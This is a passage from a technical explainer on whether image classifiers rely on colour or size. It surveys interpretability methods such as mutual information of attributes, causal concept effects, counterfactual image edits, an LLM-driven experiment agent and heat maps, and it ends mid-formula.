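If all 50 animals are equally common, this is $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. Aysel turns each attribute value into a yes-or-no answer $A$ by checking whether it is above a threshold. The uncertainty that remains once the answer is known is

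$$H(Y \mid A) = -\sum_{a \in \{0,1\}}\sum_y P(y,a)\log_2 P(y \mid a),$$

and the mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

A yes-or-no attribute can carry at most one bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(Y;A)$ also equals $H(A) - H(A \mid Y)$ and cannot exceed $H(A)$, the uncertainty about the answer. That uncertainty reaches its maximum of one bit when yes and no are equally likely. For example, a question that splits 50 equally common animals into two groups of 25 reduces the uncertainty about the animal by one bit, from $\log_2 50$ to $\log_2 25$. A question whose answer is yes for only one of the 50 animals carries just 0.14 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. Distinguishing all 50 animals takes at least six yes-or-no attributes, even if the attributes are perfect.

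Aysel calculates the information twice for each attribute, once from the experts' table and once from the values that the model predicts for the test photographs.

| Attribute | Experts' table (bits) | Network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Grey | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Black | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Brown | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Orange | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Yellow | 0.40 | 0.40 |
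| Red | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| **Average of the colour words** | 0.649 | 0.291 |
| Small | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Big | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| **Average of the size words** | 0.965 | 0.235 |

The experts' values depend only on how evenly a word divides the 50 animals. The value for "red" is what we would expect if the word applied to one animal, and the values for "blue", "orange" and "yellow" are what we would expect if each applied to four. The network's values also depend on how consistently it gives the same answer for pictures of the same animal, and even moderate inconsistency lowers them substantially. If a word applied to half the animals and the network answered correctly for 83 per cent of the pictures, the value would be 0.34 bits, as it is for "big". At 71 per cent, it would be only 0.13 bits, as it is for "small".

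### Does the network use colour more than size?

On average, the size words fall short of the experts' values by 0.73 bits, compared with 0.36 bits for the colour words. This might suggest that the network learns colour more readily than size, as the networks did in the diagonal test by Scimeca and colleagues.

But four of the colour words have low values in the experts' table, so the network's values cannot fall far below them. Black, white, grey and brown, by contrast, divide the animals about as evenly as the size words do. They average 0.96 bits in the experts' table and 0.25 bits in the network, almost the same as the size words. The larger gap for size therefore comes mostly from the choice of words.

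The network's own averages for colour and size differ by only 0.06 bits, or 0.02 without "red". There are only two size words, and the colour words range from 0.02 to 0.52 bits. The table is therefore weak evidence that colour generally ranks above size.

According to Aysel, "big" helps less than people expect because the objects in photograph collections of this kind tend to fill most of the picture, so an elephant and a squirrel may cover similar areas. "Big" in the experts' table also refers to the living animal, whereas size in the diagonal test meant the number of pixels an object covered. A photograph shows an animal's colour directly, but the network has to infer its real size from other clues. The 0.34 bits for "big" may come from such clues, such as the bare, thick skin of elephants and hippopotamuses.

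A badly placed threshold could also have discarded most of the information in the "grey" and "spots" values. As a yes-or-no answer, "grey" carries almost no information, yet the five animals that activate it most are the hippopotamus, elephant, rhinoceros, squirrel and rat, all of which are plausibly grey. "Spots" carries less than 0.01 bits, although the dalmatian and the leopard activate it most.

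Mutual information measures how informative an attribute value is, not how much the classifier relies on it. The small network could give no weight to a "brown" value that carries 0.49 bits, and only the gradient would show this. Aysel also notes that an attribute that looks useless alone may be important in combination with others.

### Does the "red" value follow red?

"Red" is the only colour word for which the network's value is higher than the experts'. The network's value is 0.52 bits, which a yes-or-no answer can carry only if the less common answer applies to at least about 12 per cent of the pictures. The experts' value implies that they count just one animal as red, and an average animal accounts for 2 per cent of the pictures. The network's "red" attribute must therefore divide the pictures differently from the experts' labels. It may follow reddish-brown fur, which would still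 be a colour, or something else that helps to tell the animals apart.

Aysel tested whether the names mattered by shuffling the values in the experts' table, so that a tiger's values for "ground" and "water", for example, might change places. The small network learned the shuffled table as quickly as the original, and the complete model still labelled about 90 per cent of the animal photographs correctly. The 85 values are more than enough to give each of the 50 animals its own code, even a meaningless one, so an accurate model can contain a value named "red" that has nothing to do with the colour.

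The heat maps did become meaningless after the shuffling. With the original table, the map for "horns" had picked out the horns of oxen, buffaloes and antelopes. This suggests that a sensible table helps some values to match their names, but a few maps are not enough to show this for all 85. Aysel calls the degree of match "linguistic alignment", and warns that "hooves" could easily come to mean "legs" in a small collection of animals. Colour has the same problem, because a value named "white" might follow either the fur or the snow in photographs of polar bears.

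The gradients and the mutual information also describe only this attribute model, not an ordinary classifier. The ordinary ResNet101 that Aysel trained on the same animals was right 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for the version with heat maps. The two models must therefore disagree on some pictures, and they may reach the same answer on others in different ways.

### When the labels do not match the picture

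Concept bottleneck models for birds have a similar problem that starts with their training labels. Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels for individual pictures too noisy, so they gave every picture of a species the majority label for that species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the example of crows. If more than half of the crow pictures are labelled "wing colour: black", all of them receive that label, even those where the wings are hidden. A model can then get "black wing" right by recognising a crow from its beak.

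In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The voted labels agreed with the labels for individual pictures only about 82 per cent of the time, but Koh's models matched the voted labels about 97 per cent of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model can match the voted labels that often only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

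Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the individual labels alone, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, whereas bottleneck models that start from the photographs often exceed 70 per cent. Part of this gap is harmless, because the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label cannot record a shade of brown that a network could detect. They therefore treat 37 per cent as a reference point rather than a strict limit.

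Another experiment suggests that much of the extra accuracy comes from features all over the picture, which the attribute scores draw on. When the researchers restricted a network to small patches of the picture, the accuracy with which they could predict species from its attribute scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, the network used the head as a substitute when scoring attributes of the body, wings and tail. Such a model may still rely on colour, but a high score for "red wing" does not show that it relies on the colour of the wing.

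Some explanations name colours that the pictured bird does not have. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined a variant that adds the attributes to a network after training, and found that the top-ranked attribute was present in the picture only 39.2 per cent of the time. For one American redstart, the top attribute was "white throat", but the bird's throat was black.

### When red always comes with triangles

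Concept activation vectors do not depend on labels for each class, but they can also mix up attributes that occur together. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks to recognise striped triangles in artificial pictures. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score, because its vector pointed partly towards "triangle". The correct answer still depended only on stripes and shape.

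The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red. Perfect accuracy does not rule this out, because a classifier that relies partly on colour can still label every picture correctly. The explanation's score for red cannot settle the question either, because it would be high whether the network used red itself or only a shape that often appears with red.

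The "red" vector also contained "not blue" and "not green", since each object had only one colour. The choice of layer also matters, because in one network the "cross" vector appeared to count for a class at one layer and against it at the next. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking which vectors resemble each other before interpreting a score.

The method can still work when the concepts are easy to separate. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions, some of which named the wrong object. They removed the captions and measured how much accuracy remained. The concept scores for picture and caption closely matched the results of this test. But a caption has its own part of the picture, while a triangle and its colour occupy the same pixels.

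### Comparing pictures with the same true label

Another approach measures the colour in the picture itself instead of using named values, for instance by checking whether yellower fruit gets a higher score for "lemon". But a classifier that used only shape would probably show the same pattern, because many of the yellow fruits are lemons and their shape gives them high scores.

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by comparing pictures with the same true label. If yellower lemons get higher "lemon" scores than greener lemons, the true label cannot be the reason. Formally, a feature $X$ is relevant to the prediction $P$ if the two remain statistically dependent once the true label $GT$ is fixed:

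$$X \not\perp P \mid GT.$$

The argument rests on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction comes after the picture, so it cannot cause the fruit's colour. In the researchers' model, the true label is the only possible common cause, and the comparison holds it fixed. Any remaining dependence must therefore mean that the colour influences the prediction.

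Reimers and colleagues first tried this on noisy pictures of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross, so each predicted the network's output almost perfectly. Because the network had a single filter, the researchers could look up which pattern it had learned. When they held the true label fixed, only that pattern still showed a dependence on the output.

They then tested a classifier that distinguished white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. Birdwatchers tell the two apart by the white-throated sparrow's white throat and the yellow patches near its eyes. The researchers measured the area and average hue of both markings in 120 photographs and found that none of the four measurements was relevant to the classifier's output.

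This result is only weak evidence that there is no dependence, because a test on 120 photographs can easily miss a moderate effect. Also, white has no hue, so the average hue of a white throat mostly reflects the lighting and small variations between pixels. Measuring it could hardly have revealed whether the classifier used the whiteness of the throat.

The method also needs colour to vary within a class. In the set of red circles and blue squares, every circle is red and every square is blue, so the method cannot compare different colours within either class and would not detect a classifier that relied on colour alone. The same applies to yellow school buses and any other class with a nearly constant colour, where colour is most likely to become a shortcut.

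A positive result can mislead too. Suppose many of the green lemons are still on the tree. The classifier might give them lower scores because of the leaves, and the fruit's green colour would then appear relevant. Holding the true label constant does not remove the connection between green fruit and leaves, so a researcher would also have to account for the background.

To test size, Reimers and colleagues used a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. The share of the picture that an object covered was relevant for 73 of the 80 classes in one classifier and 69 in another. This is compatible with the low values for "big" and "small" in Aysel's results, because the area an object covers affects how easy it is to recognise whatever its real size, as the ImageNet-E tests showed. Reimers's test gives only a yes or no for each feature, so it cannot show whether colour matters more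 than size.

### Which attributes change with the label?

Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, explain a classifier's decision by contrasting it with another possible answer. They add a small disturbance to a picture, calculated to make the classifier choose the wrong class, and record which predicted attributes change. For one picture of a cardinal, the predicted attributes changed from "crested head" and "red beak" to "plain head" and "black beak" when the predicted class changed to "pine grosbeak". Attributes of the new class, such as "black beak", are called counter-attributes. An earlier study, *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a painted bunting whose predicted attributes changed from a red belly and blue head to a white belly and white head as the label changed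 to "herring gull".

The contrast adds something that a list of important attributes lacks. In this method, the match between a picture and a class is the sum of the picture's attribute values $a_k$, each multiplied by the class's own value $\phi_k$. The difference between the matches for two classes is therefore

$$\sum_k a_k\left[\phi_k(\text{cardinal}) - \phi_k(\text{grosbeak})\right].$$

An attribute with the same value for both classes does not affect the choice between them. If two birds had the same value for "red breast", that attribute would not help to tell them apart, even if it clearly separated a cardinal from a crow. Reliance on colour can therefore depend on which two classes are being compared, and a single figure for each attribute does not show this.

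These examples are weak evidence about colour, though, because the disturbance is much too small to turn a red beak black. The "black beak" value ($a_k$ in the chain rule) must have risen while the beak stayed red. The change in the attributes shows which class the altered picture now resembles for the model, but not that the beak's colour caused the original decision.

The attributes also come from a separate model. Gulshad and colleagues trained it on features from the ordinary classifier, but they designed the disturbances to fool only the ordinary classifier. On the bird photographs, the weakest disturbance reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 81 to 31 per cent. The attribute model's accuracy fell by only about 20 points, from 76.9 per cent. So for at least a quarter of the pictures, the attribute model identified the species correctly when the ordinary classifier was wrong,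 and its attributes could not explain the mistake.

The attribute model chooses a class from its attributes, so when its answer changes, the attributes must move towards the new class. Agreement between the attributes and the answer is therefore partly built into the method. Testing whether the cardinal's red beak matters would require a picture in which the beak is actually black and the rest of the bird is the same.

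## Can changing one attribute show that colour caused the decision?

Changing one attribute can show that colour caused the decision if the change alters nothing else that affects the classifier. A trained classifier gives the same scores every time it receives the same pixels, so if its score for "cardinal" falls when someone turns the bird's beak from red to black, the new pixels must have caused the fall. It is harder to confirm that only the beak's colour changed, because an editing program may also have blurred the beak's edge or darkened the feathers around it.

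### The causal concept effect

An intervention changes one thing on purpose and holds everything else fixed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use interventions to define how much a concept, such as "red" or "car", matters to a classifier $f$:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right].$$

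Here $I$ is a picture, $f(I)$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pictures. $do(C=1)$ means that the experimenter puts the concept into every picture, and $do(C=0)$ means that the experimenter removes it from every picture. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't, and this observed difference would mix the effect of the concept with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

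Suppose a test set has 100 circles, 90 red and 10 blue, and 100 squares, 10 red and 90 blue. The shape classifier with weights 0 and 3 gives every circle a 95 per cent probability of class A and every square 5 per cent. The average probability is 86 per cent for the red pictures, because most of them are circles, and 14 per cent for the blue ones, because most of them are squares. The observed difference is 72 percentage points, even though painting a red circle blue would not change its probability.

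| Classifier (weights on colour and shape) | Observed difference | Causal effect of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only (0, 3) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Mixed (2, 1) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Colour only (3, 0) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The observed difference is large for all three classifiers, and only the causal effect reveals that the first one ignores colour.

The causal effect is an average, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If yellow raised the score for "lemon" by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the average would be zero. The causal effect also depends on the replacement colour, since replacing yellow with grey removes the colour cue, whereas green makes it misleading.

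### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on pictures of a single bar, which was horizontal in one class and vertical in the other. They drew the bars themselves, so they could switch each one between red and green without changing its position or width. In one training set, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network classified each bar the same way in either colour, so the causal effect of colour was zero. The concept activation vector method nevertheless gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

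They then varied how closely colour matched the class. The fourth column gives their estimate from pairs of generated pictures. They compared this estimate with the true effect.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True causal effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Observed difference | Concept vector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
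| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a network that ignored colour and recognised every bar would still have an observed difference of 0.20 because of the make-up of the set, so the measured value of 0.21 is what we would expect from a network that does not rely on colour. In the last row, the network did learn to rely on colour, but its reliance was only a little more than half the observed difference.

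A similar pattern appeared in photographs of faces, where the task was to tell women from men and the concept was blonde hair. When 99 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men in the training set were blonde, changing the hair colour shifted the output by about 0.52. When those shares were 60 and 40 per cent, the shift was only 0.05, but the concept vector score was still 0.755. Hair colour in a real photograph can't be changed exactly, so these effects are estimates made with an image generator called StarGAN.

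### Three ways to change a colour

The simplest edit is to outline the object and shift the hue of the pixels inside that outline, called a mask. This leaves the object's edges in place but can change its brightness. Half a turn of the colour wheel takes pure yellow to pure blue, and the greyscale formula gives yellow a brightness of 226 and blue only 29. A blue lemon on dark leaves therefore has less contrast than a yellow one, and its shape may be harder to make out. An inaccurate mask also leaves a yellow rim, and the fruit's reflection on a plate stays yellow because it is outside the mask.

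A rendered scene avoids these problems because the experimenter can change the colour in the scene's description and redraw it with the same shapes, positions and lighting. The bars are a very simple example of such a scene. However, a classifier trained on photographs may respond differently to drawn or rendered objects.

Generative models can make more natural changes to photographs. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from that list and a colour label. They produced pairs of pictures by giving the model the same list with two different labels. For the estimates in the table, the model generated both pictures in each pair. When the researchers compared existing pictures with the model's recoloured versions, the estimate fell from 0.59 to 0.30 in the last row and from 0.44 to 0.04 in the second, possibly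 because rebuilding a picture introduces small flaws, which then appear in only one picture of the pair.

Newer methods use diffusion models. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) runs the model backwards to recover the noise from which it could reproduce the photograph, changes the chosen attribute, then runs the model forwards again. Starting from the same noise helps to keep the rest of the picture the same. The method also updates attributes that depend on the chosen one, which makes the result more realistic but can spoil a test of colour. If it turns a banana brown and also wrinkles its skin, either change could have affected the classifier's score.

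Editing one attribute can also change others unintentionally. *Causal-Adapter* and similar methods must set how strongly the generator follows the new description, and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that this guidance can amplify attributes that nobody meant to change. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between controlling the chosen attribute and preserving the identity of the original. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that models of similar accuracy can rely on quite different irrelevant features, but it warns that if a generator fails to separate the features, some could end up in the wrong category.

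Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on a generator. First, changing the class of an image, such as turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large effect on the classifier. On coloured digits, they measured an effect of 0.152 on a scale with a maximum of 0.2. Second, changing a label unrelated to the picture should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. A generator that fails either check is unsuitable, but one that passes both may still alter an object's shape when it changes the colour.

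### Size is harder to change

An editor can recolour an object without changing anything outside its outline, but resizing it always changes the surrounding picture. Shrinking an animal from 10 to 5 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture exposes about 2,500 pixels of background that the camera never recorded, so the editor has to invent them. Enlarging the animal hides some of the background. Moving the camera back keeps the animal and its surroundings in proportion, but adds new scenery at the edges of the picture.

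Some experiments avoid the problem by not varying size. Goyal and colleagues pasted objects into pictures of bathrooms and showers, keeping each object's size and position fixed and changing only whether it was there. The ImageNet-E tests varied size, but their image generator slightly lowered accuracy by itself.

Even a rendered scene cannot fully separate size from colour. Doubling the width and height of a red square on a black background quadruples the number of red pixels. This would change the score of a classifier that sums the red channel, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on size. Mistaking reliance on size for reliance on colour is easier to avoid, because repainting the square does not change the number of lit pixels.

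The effects of colour and size are also hard to compare because changes in hue and changes in size have no common unit. A fair comparison could follow the diagonal test and change each property to the value typical of another class. If the effect were then 0.4 for colour and 0.1 for size, another class's colour would mislead the classifier more than another class's size would.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

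All these methods require somebody to decide which attribute to change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates that decision. Its agent is a program in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes code to run experiments and reads the results. A user gives the agent a vision model and an object, such as a vase. The agent then looks for what else in the picture raises or lowers the vision model's score when a vase is present.

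The agent can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores and treat each property they share as a hypothesis. To test a hypothesis, it writes descriptions for an image generator or tells an image editor what to change, such as the colour of a suit. It then runs the vision model on the new pictures, compares the scores and updates its list of hypotheses. It repeats this until it reaches a one-sentence conclusion.

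A second stage checks the conclusion on new pictures. A separate copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty include the object, but only the first ten have the supposed property. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent looks at the exceptions, forms new hypotheses and starts again. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four.

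In one example, the vision model detected suits and the agent considered colour first. Three pictures from its test of black suits scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22, which did not suggest a consistent preference. The agent then concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. In the check, however, some pictures in corporate settings scored low and some in other settings scored high. After further tests, the agent concluded that the model favoured suits worn by men. Li and colleagues show three pictures that should have scored high if this was true, which scored 0.65 to 0.75, and three that should have scored low, which scored 0.17 to 0.27. The conclusion about men was right, but three pictures from the black-suit test are too few to rule out a smaller effect of colour.

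### Twenty-five models that depend on colour

Li and colleagues knew the right answer because they had built the dependency into the model. Their benchmark has 130 such models, covering 18 kinds of dependency. Each combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. For example, one combination could detect buses and check whether they are red. If the detector finds a bus and the second model finds that it is red, the combined model returns the detector's full score. For any other bus, it multiplies the score by $1-\alpha$, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.08 when $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.4 when $\alpha = 0.5$. If the detector finds no bus, the combined model returns a random score below 0.1.

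Twenty-five of the 130 models depend on colour, one for each combination of five objects (bus, umbrella, tie, kite and frisbee) and five colours (red, green, blue, black and white). Others depend on material, setting, or the age or gender of a person in the picture. None depends on the object's size, so the benchmark cannot show whether the agent detects colour more easily than size.

The main measure of success is a predictiveness score. A language model uses the agent's conclusion to describe ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and the predictiveness score is the fraction that the vision model scores as predicted. Across the benchmark, the average rose over successive rounds and approached the score of a correct description. It was higher than the average for each of three other methods, including one that ran ten agents without the second stage and kept the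 best answer. For the colour models, the agent's scores on its own check also rose over the rounds. Li and colleagues do not report how many of these 25 models' colours the agent named correctly.

Another language model, GPT-4, also judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. For strong dependencies, it chose the agent's description over those of the other methods 59 to 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. A 60 per cent rate could arise if the descriptions were equally good for four fifths of the models and the agent's was clearly better for the rest.

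Combinations of attributes were harder. Li and colleagues built five models that required two attributes at once, such as a bus detector that required a red bus in a city, and the agent found both attributes for four of them. In another five models, either attribute was enough for a full score, and the agent found both for only one. Similarly, if a classifier accepts a lemon that has either the right colour or the right shape, an agent that has found the effect of shape may stop before it tests colour.

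### How reliable are the agent's conclusions?

The second stage checks whether a conclusion predicts the scores, but a conclusion can predict them without identifying the cause. The instructions call for variety in everything except the supposed property, so the twenty pictures are not ten pairs that each differ in only one attribute. The image generator may also add things that usually go with that property. If many of its red buses are double-deckers, for example, high scores for "red bus" might come from the shape. Editing a single picture gives better evidence of the cause. The agent can do this in the first stage, but the final check does not require it.

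The benchmark may also be easier than the same task on an ordinary classifier. The agent's instructions give a detector that prefers white dogs as an example of a good answer, which suggests looking for colour. The built-in dependencies are simple rules, each of which the language model can state in a few words. Their ground truth is imperfect because the model that checks for "a red bus" compares pictures with text, as CLIP does, and might sometimes accept a white bus beside a red car.

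The agent handled faulty tools fairly well. When Li and colleagues replaced half of its requests to the image generator with blank ones, it detected the problem in 80 per cent of the affected trials. They also varied how often the generator drew men while the agent tested a tie detector that relied on men. The agent always found this dependency, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men.

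When applied to CLIP and to YOLOv8, an object detector, the agent mainly reported effects of setting and pose. It concluded, for instance, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom. Generated pictures that fitted the description scored 0.22 on average, and the others scored 0.17. In real photographs, the averages were 0.25 and 0.23, so the gap was less than half as large. A colour effect measured only in generated pictures would also need to be checked in real photographs.

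### Colour in birds and leaves

Another system, DiffEx, ranks a long list of attributes by editing photographs. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, asked GPT-4 to list attributes for each kind of picture, from broad ones such as "beard" to narrower ones such as "goatee". The system tests the broad attributes first and explores only the most influential ones in more detail. A diffusion model makes each edit, and the influence of attribute $s$ on the score for class $y$ is

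$$I(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f(x_i',y) - f(x_i,y)\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is an original photograph and $x_i'$ is the edited copy. Because the formula ignores the sign of each change, positive and negative effects cannot cancel. For the same reason, any accidental change that moves the score up or down adds to the total.

| Bird attribute | Influence | Leaf attribute | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
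| Colour of upperparts | 0.55 | Base colour | 0.97 |
| Head colour | 0.55 | Vein colour | 0.91 |
| Beak shape | 0.38 | Spots | 0.84 |
| Beak colour | 0.37 | Size of blight | 0.16 |
| Wing pattern | 0.29 | Texture | 0.07 |
| Feather texture | 0.04 | Discoloration | 0.04 |

Colour ranks first in both lists. The bird result is consistent with the large losses that Singh and colleagues found when they converted bird photographs to greyscale. The leaf task was to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, and colour is a legitimate sign of disease.

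The ranking does not show that colour matters more than shape or size in general. The six colours among the top ten bird attributes have an average influence of 0.38, the same as beak shape. "Size of blight" refers to the size of a diseased patch, not of the whole leaf. The scores also depend on how much of the picture each edit changes, and recolouring a whole leaf alters far more pixels than enlarging a patch. "Discoloration" scored only 0.04 even though it describes a colour change, possibly because the editor made the change only faintly.

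Kazimi and colleagues asked 50 people whether the edits changed anything besides the intended attribute. On a scale where 5 meant only the intended attribute had changed, the average rating was 3.2 for both birds and faces. Some of the influence of "head colour" could therefore come from changes to the head's shape or the background. To estimate how much, one could run the photographs through the editor without requesting a change and compare the resulting scores with those in the table.

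### An earlier study of objects and backgrounds

Before diffusion editors were widely available, researchers tested parts of a picture by damaging them. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects and of 18 attributes in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, a collection they called RIVAL10. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured the accuracy that remained. Their relative foreground sensitivity is

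$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},$$

where $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. A positive value means that noise on the object does more damage. The denominator allows for how large the gap could be, so accuracies of 80 and 60 per cent give 0.33, and so do 90 and 80 per cent.

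ResNets trained on deliberately misleading images were more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than ordinary ResNets. For pictures of ships, noise in the background often hurt classification more than noise on the ship, apparently because the networks used the water to identify ships.

The study is mostly of historical interest for colour, because its attributes include beaks, wheels and wings but not the colour of the object. Only "colored eyes" and "patterned" come close. Moayeri and colleagues also replaced single attributes with grey, which removes their shape and texture along with their colour. This usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the largest average loss, in CLIP's ResNets, was about 3.5 points. The losses may have been small because a bird without a visible beak still has wings and feathers, and because the ten classes were very different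 from one another.

A small effect from changing one attribute can mean that the classifier is able to use other cues instead. Kazimi and colleagues found an example of this in a classifier that estimates people's ages. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone made little difference, but changing both greatly lowered the predicted age. A thorough test of colour would also recolour objects whose shape is partly hidden, so that the classifier has fewer other cues to use.

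### Is a greyscale test good enough?

Converting a picture to greyscale or shifting its hues is also an intervention, though a crude one that changes the whole picture. It needs no image generator, and anyone who repeats it gets the same pictures.

| Test | What else may change | Cost beyond running the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Colour of the background | Almost none |
| Hue shift of the whole picture | Colour of the background, brightness | Almost none |
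| Hue shift within a mask | Brightness, edges of the object | One outline per object |
| Edit by a generative model | Shape, texture, background | One run of the generator per edit |
| Self-reflective agent | All of these, and the choice of scene | Up to about $3 per object |

Each of the agent's rounds takes 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card. At two to four rounds per class, examining ImageNet's 1,000 classes one after another would take two to eight weeks. A greyscale test of all 50,000 validation photographs needs only one more pass through the classifier, which probably takes minutes.

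*FACTOR* (2026), a method for correcting object detectors, also uses fixed transformations, such as changes of brightness, contrast and texture, instead of a generator. The paper argues that any difference in the output must come from the model's sensitivity to those properties. This claim is too strong because one of the transformations, blur, also removes details of shape. The argument is stronger for a change of hue that keeps brightness the same.

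Greyscale and hue shifts are therefore a sensible first test for most questions about colour. A generative model is worth using only for changes that a formula cannot make, such as replacing the pattern on a wing. The agent is most useful when nobody knows which attribute to suspect.

When the suspected cue is already known, a mask may be enough to test it. For example, a researcher can test whether a classifier still labels a school bus correctly when it is red by outlining the buses in the 50 validation photographs of that class, turning the yellow paint red at the same brightness and counting how many labels change. If 20 change, the estimated rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Recolouring the road by the same amount would show whether the labels changed because of the bus's colour or because the picture looked odd.

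## When do heat maps mislead about colour?

A heat map can mislead about colour when the colour covers the same pixels as another cue, such as an apple's round shape. The map highlights the apple but doesn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered to the classifier. Common methods also tend to highlight whatever stands out in a picture, including things that don't help the network predict the label. Heat maps are more useful when a colour cue is in a separate part of the picture, such as a coloured sticker in one corner.

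### Two ways to compute a map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the gradient heat map. For each pixel value $x$, the method calculates $\partial z/\partial x$, which is how quickly the class score $z$ changes when $x$ changes slightly. Each position has three gradients, one per colour channel, which the method usually merges into one number, for example by averaging their absolute values.

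Merging the colour channels into one value per position discards evidence about colour. Suppose one network's score depends on red minus blue, so its gradients for red, green and blue at some position are 1, 0 and −1. Another network's score depends only on brightness, with a gradient of 2/3 in each channel. The average absolute gradient is 2/3 for both, so their heat maps look the same at that position.

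*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter $k$ in that layer produces a coarse grid of activations $A^k$, with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight for each filter, and then adds up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right).$$

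Suppose one filter responds to red areas and another to round objects. Both have an activation of 1 on the apple and 0 elsewhere. A colour classifier might give the two filters weights of 3 and 0, a shape classifier 0 and 3, and a mixed one 2 and 1. In all three cases the map is 3 on the apple and 0 elsewhere.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting demonstrated this with a real network in *Right for the Right Concept* (2020). Each digit had its own colour in their training set, but the colours no longer matched in the test set. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent in training to 23 per cent in the test, so the network had mostly learned colour. When it mistook a zero in the nines' colour for a nine, Grad-CAM correctly highlighted the zero, but the map did not show that colour had caused the mistake. Aysel's separate maps for "white" and "brown" in the bear photograph do identify a property, but only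 if those names are accurate.

When a heat map marks a plausible part of the picture, a viewer may not suspect that the classifier is relying on colour. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using pictures in which red jerseys were more common in basketball. Most of the Grad-CAM maps marked the jersey and shorts. Tong and Kagal point out that most people would see nothing wrong with this, since sports clothes seem a sensible way to tell the players apart.

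### Splitting importance by colour

Drawing a separate heat map for each colour channel does not isolate the effect of colour, because the red channel also contains information about shape. A red apple on a black background appears only in the red channel, so a network could detect the apple's outline from that channel and ignore its hue. The red map would then be strong even though the classifier uses shape.

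Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues took a different approach in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020). Their method, MC-RISE, paints random parts of a picture red, green, blue, white or black and records the classifier's probability for the class. For a pixel $\lambda$ and a paint colour $k$, the importance is

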